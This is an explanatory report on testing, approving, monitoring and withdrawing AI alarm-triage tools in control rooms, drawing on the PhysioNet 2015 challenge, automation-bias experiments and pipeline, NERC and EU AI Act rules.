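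Other kinds of model also score differently from one training run to the next, because training starts from random values. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues trained each version of their model five times. The basic version's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the 0.6-point gain from one of their additions could easily be chance.

Any change to the model, its prompt or the documents it retrieves calls for a full retest. The old and new versions should be compared event by event. If each version misses a different two of 60 events, the update has fixed two problems and introduced two others, but the average is unchanged. If the model runs as an online service, the contract should stop the vendor from replacing it without notice.

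A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Developers look at the failures and reword the prompt until those events pass, so after a few rounds the score mostly measures how well the prompt fits those events. The usual protection is a second set that the developers never see. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest on hospital alarms in which the organisers kept the test recordings private and allowed each team at most 15 entries.

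### The PhysioNet challenge of 2015

That contest came from PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research. It is a useful precedent because its scoring penalised hiding a true alarm more heavily than leaving a false one on. Monitors in intensive care raise many false alarms, for example when a patient moves or a lead falls off. Teams wrote programs to decide whether an alarm for one of five life-threatening heart rhythms was true. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that 38 teams took part. They had 750 recordings for training, and the organisers ran their programs on another 500, with 157 true alarms and 343 false ones.

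Several of the rules would suit a control room. No patient appeared in both sets, and the control-room equivalent is to keep all alarms from one event in the same set. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. If a program produced no output, the organisers treated the alarm as true, so a crash could not hide an alarm. They also left out closely repeated alarms, and warned that a program that relied on its earlier decisions would carry errors from one alarm to the next.

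The score was

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms the program kept, TN the false alarms it hid, FP the false alarms it kept and FN the true alarms it hid. The contest had a real-time event, in which programs could use only data from before the alarm, and a retrospective event that added the next 30 seconds. Plešinger's team won the first and Fallet's team the second:

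| Team and event | True alarms lost | False alarms hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger, real-time | 8% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Fallet, real-time | 6% | 77% | 76.11 |
| Plešinger, with 30 more seconds | 5% | 88% | 84.96 |
| Fallet, with 30 more seconds | 1% | 80% | 85.04 |

The real-time winner's score means it lost 12 of 157 alarms for life-threatening rhythms. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the loss fell from 8 to 1 per cent when the algorithm had 30 more seconds, but those two figures come from different teams. Fallet's own program went from 6 to 1 per cent, which is still a large gain. Clifford and colleagues thought the 1 per cent loss might be acceptable, "although debatable", if hospitals could accept the delay. Thirty seconds is a long time for a patient whose heart has stopped, but it would matter far less for an overload with a six-minute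 limit.

The 1 per cent figure is also based on very few alarms. The retrospective event used 250 of the recordings and, judging by the scores, Fallet's program lost one true alarm out of roughly 83. The actual loss rate could therefore be more than 5 per cent. For ventricular fibrillation or flutter, the full 500-recording test set had only six true alarms.

Working backwards from the two retrospective scores shows that Plešinger's program suppressed four true alarms and kept 20 false ones, while Fallet's suppressed one and kept 33. The scores are almost equal, so the formula gives three more missed emergencies about the same weight as 13 more false alarms.

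A penalty of five barely separates a program that keeps every alarm, which would score 31.4 on this test set, from one that hides every alarm, which would score 30.4. The formula fails in the storm hour, when only 10 of 1,000 alarms are critical. If the other 990 count as false alarms, a tool that shows everything scores 1 and a tool that hides everything scores 95. The penalty would have to be 9,801 for the two scores to be equal.

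The cost of each error can instead set the threshold for a single alarm. If hiding a true alarm is r times as costly as showing a needless one, the tool should show any alarm whose probability of being true is above

1 / (1 + r)

With r = 5, the threshold is about 17 per cent, so the tool would hide an alarm that had a 15 per cent chance of being true. With r = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. This method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable, especially near zero.

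Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested a newer model on 498 of the PhysioNet training recordings. It reached 76.5 per cent accuracy and had an 82 per cent chance of scoring a random true alarm above a random false one. At the default threshold, it missed 65 of 158 true alarms, and its confidence was above 80 per cent in 85 of its 117 errors. Ramachandran considers it unfit to work on its own. It would score about 50 by the contest's formula, well below the 2015 winners, although they were tested on different recordings.

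Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues did much better, scoring 85.1 on a newer collection of 5,037 alarms, all for ventricular tachycardia. Their model used only the ten seconds before each alarm, and it still missed about 4 per cent of the true alarms.

For a control room, it is safer to judge critical misses separately than to include them in a combined score. The site sets the highest miss rate it will accept for critical events, rejects every method that exceeds it, and then compares how many alarms the remaining methods remove. A limit of 2 per cent would have ruled out Plešinger's program but not Fallet's, regardless of the 0.08-point difference between their scores.

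## Trials with operators: speed, accuracy and reliance

Replay, simulation and shadow mode can show whether the right alarm reaches the screen in time, but not how an operator will respond to it. The operator may overlook the alarm, spend minutes checking the tool's explanation, or believe an explanation that is wrong. Only a trial in which operators use the tool can show whether it helps them respond sooner.

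### What "faster" means

The time between an event and the operator's response has four parts. The table gives invented times for the overload on the parallel line. The overload alarm has a 40-second on-delay, while the tool reads the measurements directly.

| Interval | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the overload to the alarm or the tool's flag | 40 s | 5 s |
| Alarm or flag to the operator noticing it | 50 s | 25 s |
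| Noticing to correct diagnosis | 90 s | 165 s |
| Diagnosis to first correct action | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 3 min 30 s | 3 min 45 s |

With the tool, the operator notices the problem a minute earlier, and the vendor could truthfully advertise detection eight times as fast. The tool also correctly explains that the tripped line's load has moved to the parallel line. But the operator has seen wrong explanations before, and so opens the source records, compares the current at both ends of the line and looks up the summer rating. Diagnosis takes 75 seconds longer than without the tool, so the first command goes out 15 seconds later.

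An operator who trusted the tool might skip the checks and act within 90 seconds. That would help when the tool is right, but the operator would take the wrong action just as quickly when it is wrong. Developers can shorten the checks by showing the deciding measurement beside the explanation.

A tool therefore makes a control room faster only if it shortens the total time from the start of an event to the first correct action, without causing more missed events or wrong actions. The lost 15 seconds did no harm here because both responses in the table beat the six-minute limit for this overload.

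Average times can mislead if they leave out operators who never found the fault. Suppose six of ten operators diagnose a fault without the tool, in three minutes on average. With the tool, those six take just as long, and the other four now diagnose it in five and a half minutes. The average rises from three minutes to four, although the tool has clearly helped. The share of operators who acted correctly before the time limit is a better measure, and here it rises from 60 to 100 per cent.

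### The formaldehyde plant experiment

Researchers in Italy, Ireland and Denmark measured operators' responses in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Their 92 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering master's students, with an average age of 25. *Managing the unexpected* analyses the results of 87 of them, in four groups with increasing support:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
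|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the same simulator. It reports that the AI panel gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm and cut the written procedure down to the steps that fitted the situation.

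Each volunteer dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood. Only a field worker could repair the fault, so for 18 minutes the volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating.

The fairest test of the AI panel compares groups 3 and 4, which differed only in that panel. In both tank faults, the AI group was faster to take the first control step and to clear the low-pressure alarm (p < 0.001). It also had fewer alarms. In the alarm flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

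The researchers measured the time from the start of the fault to a control action, so the result covers all four intervals and can't show which of them the panel shortened. The AI group could respond sooner because its panel could give a warning before the alarm, and the group also had shorter instructions. A fifth group with an early warning but no diagnosis or advice would have helped separate these effects.

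Acting sooner did not clearly make the volunteers more successful. Error rates in groups 3 and 4 did not differ detectably for either tank fault, though the AI group's second fault had milder consequences. Across all groups and faults, the time to the first control step did not help predict who would fail.

For the alarm flood, the researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which rank the AI group differently:

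| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The steady rise in the regression is weak evidence that the AI helped. The regression treats the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which assumes that each added form of support has the same effect and that this effect is the same in an alarm flood as in a simple fault. The Bayesian network can let the effect vary, but its estimates come from only 21 to 23 people per group.

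With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit or a harmful effect. If 8 of the 21 people in group 3 had succeeded, at least 16 of the 21 in the AI group would have had to succeed for a chi-squared test with the usual small-sample correction to detect a benefit. The AI group kept the reactor under control for less time than group 3, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

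Prioritising the alarms had a clearer effect in the flood. Group 2 made fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer. The paper describes this longer "response time" as a drawback, but in the flood scenario it measures how long the operator held off overheating, so longer is better. The researchers ran about 30 tests between each pair of groups, and chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05. The drop in errors from prioritisation could be one of them, but the AI group's speed gains are too strong to dismiss as chance.

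The number of alarms was the best predictor of errors in the Bayesian analysis. This doesn't prove that fewer alarms would mean fewer errors, since a volunteer who handles a fault badly also causes more alarms.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found better performance and lower mental workload with the same AI support, but also a possible loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant) as people came to depend on the guidance. That loss would matter most when the guidance is wrong, but none of the three faults was designed to test this.

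### When the tool is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, for example if a triage tool hides the overload alarm and the operator never checks the line. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by adding load to the line because the tool recommended it.

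In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Both middle columns compare the number of prescribing errors that the students missed with the number they missed without alerts:

| Task | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 38.3% fewer | 33.3% more | 65.8% |
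| Simple, with interruptions | 46.6% fewer | 24.5% more | 53.5% |
| Complex | 39.2% fewer | 26.7% more | 51.7% |

The students did worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, even in simple tasks. An aid that was right in 19 of 20 simple cases would still reduce the number of missed errors by about 35 per cent overall (0.95 × 38.3 − 0.05 × 33.3). The benefit could be smaller in a control room's most serious events, because a model is more likely to be wrong about rare faults.

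Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
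|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. Still, it would be unwise to assume experienced operators will catch a tool's mistakes.

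Vendors often offer explanations as a safeguard. Mancuso (2025), writing about automation and operators' awareness, says that clear and transparent reasoning can increase trust. More trust helps only if people also become better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended manoeuvres to people, some of whom also received information meant to make the aid more transparent. When the aid was wrong, people with that information followed it in 60.6 per cent of trials, compared with 51.3 per cent for the others. The difference could easily be chance, but the result does not support the idea that transparency protects people from wrong advice.

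Overall, people in the same experiment followed the aid in 75.3 per cent of the trials where it was right and 56.6 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they detected some of its errors. An alarm tool needs a much larger gap between those two rates.

### Designing a simulator trial

A utility should test a tool with its own operators, and each of them should work both with and without it, because operators differ widely in skill. Nobody can meet the same fault twice as if it were new, so the trial needs two matched sets of scenarios, A and B. With 16 operators, the schedule could be:

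| Operators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Set A with the tool | Set B without |
| 5–8 | Set A without | Set B with the tool |
| 9–12 | Set B with the tool | Set A without |
| 13–16 | Set B without | Set A with the tool |

This schedule prevents an easier set of scenarios, or practice in the first session, from favouring the tool. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, every participant worked by hand first and then with an alarm aid. That order is fine for comparing more and less sensitive aids, one aim of the experiment, but in a test of whether an aid helps at all, any improvement from practice would look like an effect of the aid. The order of scenarios within each session should also vary, so that the hardest one doesn't always come when operators are tired.

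Each set could contain six scenarios:

| Scenario | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A serious event with only three alarms | Whether operators overlook events outside floods |
| A flood from one fault | Whether the tool speeds up diagnosis |
| A flood with a second, unrelated fault | Whether operators stop looking after the first |
| An event for which the tool names the wrong cause | Commission errors |
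| An event that the tool doesn't flag | Omission errors |
| Ordinary running | Unnecessary actions |

Interpreting the fourth and fifth scenarios requires the sessions without the tool. If half the operators miss an event that the tool did not flag, the tool may have made them less vigilant, or the event may be hard to spot. If only a tenth miss the same event without the tool, reliance on the tool is the more likely explanation.

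The rate of wrong answers is harder to set. If the tool fails in two of six scenarios, operators will soon learn to distrust it, and the trial will underestimate how often they would follow a wrong answer in service. If it fails as rarely as the vendor expects, the trial may contain no failures at all. A reasonable compromise is a day of ordinary exercises with the tool working normally, followed by sessions in which the failures come late. The 16 operators would then provide only 16 responses to a wrong diagnosis. Even if all 16 rejected it, operators could still follow such advice up to 17 per cent of the time.

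The balance between missed alarms and false alarms matters, as well as the total number of errors. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with an aid that was right in 83 per cent of trials. One version of the aid missed 11 of 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms, while the other missed 5 and raised 12. A utility could compare two settings of its tool this way to find out whether operators cope better with extra alarms or with hidden ones. But half the mine trials had a real target, so an alarm trial would need far more harmless cases.

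Four results should decide whether the tool passes:

- **Missed critical alarms.** Testers count the critical alarms to which the operator did not respond in time, including any that the tool hid.
- **Time to correct diagnosis.** Operators name the cause aloud, in both conditions, and the tester notes when they first get it right. Tool logs and eye tracking can time the earlier steps.
- **Wrong actions.** Two experts judge each command from a record that doesn't reveal whether the operator had the tool.
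- **Workload.** Operators rate the mental effort after each scenario, for instance with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

In the formaldehyde plant experiment, volunteers' ratings of their own workload and awareness were among the best predictors of error, but people who know they have just failed may rate their awareness lower. Testers can instead measure awareness by pausing the simulator and asking a factual question, such as which line is carrying the most load.

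A third condition could require operators to record their own diagnosis before the tool shows its answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people judged the guilt of defendants. Its reasoning was that people who have already made a judgement should be less likely to copy a wrong answer from the AI. The extra step takes time, so it may suit a slow leak better than an overload with a six-minute limit.

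Some facilities already suit this kind of trial. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a replica grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers sought experts in grid operations but, because of Covid restrictions, studied them one at a time. A trial of an alarm tool should include full crews, because one operator may catch another's mistake or, as at FirstEnergy in 2003, fail to pass on what a caller said.

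### Published speed figures

Published claims about speed tend to mix computing time, warning time and human response:

| Figure | What it measures | Comparison with operators |
|---|---|---|
| AEMO prototype's lookup in under a second | Computing time | None |
| OperAItor's 8 to 405 seconds per decision | Computing time | None |
| Honeywell's 5 to 10 minutes | Warning time before an alarm | None; the comparison is with the alarm |
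| Faster action in the formaldehyde plant's tank faults | Time from fault to operator's action | Operators with the AI panel against operators without it |

Computing time is often the smallest part of the response time. Cutting a lookup from five seconds to half a second saves 4.5 seconds of a response that may last several minutes. An earlier warning can save much more, but only if operators believe it and act on it. Alhazmi's simulation had no operators, so it can't settle the question either.

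None of these figures comes from a direct comparison of how quickly a tool and an unaided operator find the same event. The formaldehyde experiment measured the tool's effect on the person who has to act, which is more useful. It supports only the conclusion that inexperienced operators acted sooner with the tool on two fairly simple faults in one simulator. It doesn't show that AI finds events faster than experienced operators do, least of all in an alarm flood.

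The broader claim is probably true for some events. A program that reads every measurement every few seconds should detect a slow drift before an operator who is looking at another screen, but a simple trend alarm should do so too.

Vendors continue to launch products for alarm floods without publishing such comparisons. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* reports on an "Alarm Insight Agent" that ranks and summarises alarms during floods at power and water plants. The announcement describes how the agent is meant to help operators but gives no response times or error rates.

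### The Ofwat-funded Smart Alarm Management project

Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, is funding a project that could provide better evidence. Smart Water Magazine lists an award of £1,661,838 for the project, Smart Alarm Management (SAM). Northumbrian Water leads it with the software company Softwire, two other water companies and EEMUA, which publishes the alarm guide. The tool will group alarms by root cause and rank them, and generative AI will then gather related information and recommend an action.

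Softwire's *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning* reports that each Northumbrian Water operator handles about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, compared with a recommended 30. A rate of 200 an hour averages 33 alarms every ten minutes, more than three times the flood threshold.

The main result reported so far comes from a proof of concept that the partners completed before they won the award. It grouped alarms in real Northumbrian Water data and cut their number by 75 per cent. At that rate, a peak of 200 alarms an hour would become 50 items, still above the recommended load. In the nuclear simulator study, fixed rules achieved a similar reduction, but crews' measured performance changed little.

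Northumbrian Water expects SAM to get engineers to the right place faster, but neither the company nor Softwire reports how quickly operators responded with the proof of concept, how often it grouped unrelated alarms, or whether it hid a critical one. If it grouped a burst main under a failed pump, the alarm count would fall but the engineer would go to the wrong site.

The project launched in July 2026. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reports that the technical team has since completed the tool's architecture designs and a plan for its AI features. This work doesn't test the tool's effect on operators. A second team is writing alarm management guidelines for water companies, based on oil and gas industry standards. Because those guidelines may themselves reduce the number of alarms, the partners should time operators on the repaired alarm list, with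 and without SAM.

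## Approval, monitoring and withdrawal in service

Once a tool has passed its tests and its trial with operators, the site has to decide what it may do. That decision goes out of date as engineers replace relays, vendors update models and operators get used to a short alarm list. Whoever approves the tool therefore needs to record those permissions, how staff will notice that the tool is going wrong, and who will then withdraw it.

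### The approval file

An operator should be able to read the approval file in a few minutes during a shift. For the utility with the two parallel lines, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted powers | Explain and group all alarms; hide alarms in 14 listed classes, such as cooling-fan alarms on lightly loaded transformers |
| Protected alarms | 212 named alarms, which a check outside the model always displays |
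| Version | Model 3.2, with the prompt and documents used in the tests |
| Test results | Deciding alarm in view in time for 59 of 59 critical events; the true miss rate could still be 5% |
| Known failures | Merges faults at neighbouring substations that start within two minutes of each other |
| Owner | The control room manager, with a named deputy |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A protected alarm fails to appear; two test alarms in a row go missing; a hidden alarm needed a response |
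| Expiry | Hiding stops after 12 months unless the owner renews it |

CISA considers it vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, so known failures belong in the file even if the vendor promises to fix them. An assessment can easily overlook the events a tool misses, as CISA's own worked example shows. It describes a fictional tool that predicts generator failures, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The success measures are less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better overall equipment effectiveness, none of which directly counts the failures the tool did not predict.

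The owner should not be someone whose performance review depends on reducing the alarm count. Only the owner can extend what the tool is allowed to do, but any operator should be able to turn off alarm hiding immediately, without asking permission. The contract should reflect CISA's recommendation that companies keep control over disabling AI features and have vendors disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

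### Releasing one power at a time

It is safest to start with explanations, because a wrong note leaves the alarm in view, and to leave hiding until last.

| Step | Evidence needed first | Reason to go back a step |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Replay and shadow-mode results better than those of a simple rule table | Operators keep reporting wrong causes |
| Group | Tests with two faults at once; an operator trial with no rise in missed events | A separate fault turns up inside a group |
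| Reorder | A timed replay with every deciding alarm on the first screen in time | A deciding alarm drops off the first screen |
| Hide listed classes | A reviewed record of each class, including floods | A hidden alarm needed a response |

Each step can produce evidence for the next. While operators use the explanations, the tool can log the alarms it would have hidden, and reviewers can check how many needed a response. But the tool is already influencing operators at this step, and an operator may ignore an alarm because its note reads "expected after line trip". The log will then make it look as if hiding that alarm would have been harmless. Reviewers should therefore rely on measurements and repair records to judge whether an alarm needed a response.

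A fixed period, such as three months, is a poor basis for moving up a step. A control room with two floods a month would have six in that time, and six without a serious error are consistent with serious errors in up to 39 per cent of floods. A minimum number of floods is a better basis, with replayed and simulated floods added to the real ones. A site with several desks can also release each new power at one desk first, while the others keep the full list.

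Each class of alarm needs its own evidence before the tool is allowed to hide it. Suppose the fan alarm on lightly loaded transformers has sounded 3,000 times, and reviewers found no case that needed a response. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate of alarms needing a response could still be 0.1 per cent. If the alarm sounds 2,000 times a year, the tool could hide two a year that needed a response. The site has to decide whether it can accept that, given the worst that could follow from missing one.

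Collecting this evidence may make the model unnecessary. If the fan alarm never needs a response while the transformer carries less than 40 per cent of its rating, an engineer can write that condition as a fixed rule. A learned model is worth considering only for conditions too complicated to write down, which are also the hardest for reviewers to check.

### Logging and sampling the hidden alarms

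A test alarm sent through the whole system every minute shows that the tool is running, but staff also need a record of every alarm it hides, delays or moves off the first screen to check whether it is hiding the right ones. Each entry should include the time, the model version, the score, the main inputs and their age, and when the alarm came back into view. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's. Without a separate identity, a reviewer could mistake an alarm hidden by the model for one that an operator shelved.

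Reviewers can also check for missing alarms, because every alarm that SCADA raised should appear in either the display log or the hidden log. In this invented review for September, SCADA raised 6,000 alarms. The display log has 3,590 and the hidden log has 2,400, so ten are missing. Of the month's 43,200 test alarms, 43,198 arrived. The two failures were consecutive and happened when the tool restarted on 12 September. The display switched to the raw list after the second failure, as planned, but the tool had already lost the ten alarms. None of the ten needed a response. The owner asks the vendor to make the tool reread recent alarms after every restart.

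Two reviewers check a sample of the hidden alarms: every alarm hidden during an alarm flood or a logged incident, one in three of those from recently changed equipment, and one in 20 of the rest.

| Where the tool hid alarms | Hidden | Checked | Needed a response | Estimate for all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During floods and logged incidents | 120 | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| On equipment changed in the past three months | 300 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
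| Everywhere else | 1,980 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,400 | 319 | 3 | 7 |

At three minutes per alarm, the checks take about 16 hours. They suggest that the tool hid about seven alarms that needed a response, but the true number could be much higher. In the last group, reviewers checked 99 of the 1,980 alarms and found none that needed a response, which is consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent, or 59 alarms. If they checked 99 a month for a year and still found none, that upper limit would fall to about five alarms a month, provided that neither the tool nor the grid had changed much.

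During an alarm flood, the tool hid a transformer's cooling fan alarm because its model treated the transformer as lightly loaded. The model had used a reading from before a line fault, and the load had doubled since then. An operator found the alarm in the raw list 25 minutes later, in time to act. The owner stops the tool from hiding fan alarms until it can reject old readings.

The other two alarms came from new relays and had names similar to those of older, harmless alarms. The owner bars the tool from hiding alarms from equipment changed in the past three months. This rule adds about ten alarms a day to the display, which is worth accepting to remove six of the estimated seven errors.

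### Drift, incidents and changes

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant or its data becomes less like the data the model learned from. Missed critical alarms are too rare for staff to detect drift from them within a useful time. At a site with 20 critical events a year, a tool that misses 1 per cent of them will miss one every five years on average. If the miss rate doubles, the tool will still miss only one every two and a half years.

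Drift limits therefore have to use measures based on frequent events, such as the share of alarms hidden each week. If that share averaged 40 per cent during the trial, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the site could investigate any week outside 34 to 46 per cent. In the September example, the share was exactly 40 per cent, so these limits would have missed the tool's mistakes on new relays. The site should also set limits for each substation and type of equipment, where a change in the share caused by such mistakes would be easier to see.

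After every incident, staff should list the alarms that the tool hid, moved or grouped during it and in the hour before, and ask whether anyone would have acted sooner if they had seen those alarms. They should do the same for near misses and incidents that operators handled well. They should also search repair records and calls from the public for events that the control room never logged, since at Marshall a gas utility worker reported the oil.

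The site should retest the model after any change to alarm names, setpoints, the network or the model itself, and keep the last approved version ready to restore. CISA advises owners to update models continuously with new operating data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. In alarm triage, continuous updating could set off the retraining loop, so freezing the model between approved updates is safer.

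### Withdrawing the tool and working without it

Withdrawing the tool can itself overload operators. If it fails during an alarm flood, 135 hidden alarms could return at once to an operator who has worked from a short list for a year. The display should mark the restored alarms, sort them by their original priority and keep the protected alarms on their own panel. If only one function is at fault, the owner can withdraw just that one. For example, the tool could lose permission to hide alarms but continue to group them.

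Operators need to practise working without the tool. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need during a failure. A site could run one shift in ten without the tool, so an operator who works 180 shifts a year would work 18 without it. If alarm floods occur in 5 per cent of shifts, that operator would meet about one flood a year without the tool, so most flood practice has to take place in a simulator. Operators see every alarm during shifts without the tool, so their responses also provide training data that the tool has not influenced.

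### Binding rules and advice

Pipeline and grid rules apply to the control room whether or not it uses AI. The EU's AI Act regulates the tool itself, but only some triage tools may fall within its strictest category.

| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 49 CFR 195.446 and 192.631 | Binding | US companies that control liquid or gas pipelines through SCADA |
| NERC TOP-010 and IRO-018 | Binding | Transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators |
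| EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure category | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers, if the tool is a safety component |
| CISA and partners' guidance, December 2025 | Advice | Nobody |
| NERC's white paper on AI, November 2024 | Advice | Nobody |

CISA and its partners say that their guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing legal duty. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is also not binding, because only NERC's reliability standards bind utilities. Such advice can still be useful where technical standards are lacking. CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so a company may not find a technical standard written for AI in control rooms.

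### US pipeline rules

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates American pipelines. It created the control-room duties in PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), a rule published almost eight months before the Marshall rupture. The first deadlines came a year after the rupture. eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, the online text as of 6 August 2026, covers hazardous liquids such as oil. A parallel section, 192.631, covers gas. Alday (2015), in *Control Room Management Educational Program*, quotes the same requirement from both: a written alarm management plan "to provide for effective controller response to alarms". (The rules call the company the operator, and the person at the console the controller.)

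The liquid-pipeline rule doesn't mention AI, but several of its duties affect a triage tool:

| Duty in § 195.446 | What it means for a triage tool |
|---|---|
| Every month, identify points affecting safety that have had alarms inhibited or generated false alarms | List every safety point whose alarms the tool hid |
| Every year, check safety-related setpoints and alarm descriptions | Check that the tool uses the same values and names |
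| Every year, monitor controllers' workload so that they have time to react to alarms | Include the time they spend checking the tool |
| Compare displays with field equipment after changes that affect pipeline safety | Check that alarms reach the new display |
| Coordinate changes to pipeline equipment with the control room | Tell the tool's owner before the equipment changes |
| Review reportable accidents for the part played by SCADA configuration and performance | Include what the tool hid or moved |

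The right-hand column is a cautious reading, because it is unclear from the rule whether a model that hides an alarm has "inhibited" it. A company could argue that SCADA still raised the alarm and that the tool only left it off one display. It is also unclear whether the words "for periods of time exceeding that required for associated maintenance or operating activities" apply to inhibited alarms or only to values that staff have entered by hand. But the controller does not see an alarm in either case, whether a model hid it or somebody switched it off, so leaving hidden alarms out of the monthly list would defeat the purpose of the check.

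A sampled review is not enough for this duty. If the 2,400 hidden alarms in the September example had come from 310 points on a pipeline, and 41 of those points affected safety, the company would need to identify all 41. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a presentation from the Texas pipeline regulator, adds that the monthly analysis should include a process for correcting faults and returning points to service.

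Alday asks companies whether they defined "alarm" and "safety-related" to help controllers respond or to shorten the monthly review. The same question applies to triage tools, because a company could shorten its monthly list by relabelling hidden alarms as "filtered notifications" without giving controllers any more information.

### NERC standards on the alarm processor

During the 2003 blackout, operators did not know their alarms had stopped, and the grid industry later adopted a requirement aimed at that failure. *TOP-010-1*, as published by WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. This applies to transmission operators and to balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand in balance. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas. NERC revises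 its standards, so utilities should confirm which versions are in force.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives a "heartbeat" or "watchdog" as an example of a monitor for the alarm processor. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, but the drafters removed "independent" for clarity. The monitor can run inside the same system as the alarm processor, provided that a single failure does not stop both.

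The requirement does not specify whether a triage tool is part of the alarm processor. If operators see alarms only through the tool, it performs the processor's final step of presenting alarms, and a utility should monitor it as part of the processor. If the raw list stays open on another screen, the tool looks more like an optional extra. A monitor that checks only the old alarm software would report no fault if the tool's display froze, but the minute-by-minute test alarm would catch the failure.

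Even a perfect monitor covers only one kind of failure and would not detect a tool that runs normally but hides the overload alarm.

TOP-010 also requires procedures for showing operators the quality of their real-time data. NERC's examples of poor data include readings outside a set range, readings that have not updated in time, and values entered by hand. If a language model receives a line's load but not the flag marking it as stale, its summary may present an old number as current. The tool should pass such flags on to the operator and should not hide any alarm based on flagged data.

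### The EU AI Act and safety components

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil and chemicals are not on that list, so a refinery's triage tool would appear to fall outside this category, though it could still count as high-risk through the Act's separate route for regulated products.

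The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including critical infrastructure, and, according to Leaseurope (2026), from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the main obligations are otherwise unchanged. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

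Whether a triage tool is a safety component is uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the term, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can qualify under the draft if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these, even if nobody intended it for safety.

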